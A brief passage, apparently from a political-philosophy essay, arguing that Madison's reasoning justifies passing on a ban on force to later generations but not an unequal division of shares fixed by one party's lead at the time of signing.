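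Madison's argument supports passing on the ban on force, because B's and C's grandchildren would gain as much from it as anyone. But it does not support passing on a division of 66.7 to 26.7, which would give B's grandchildren less only because A happened to be ahead in the year of the signing.
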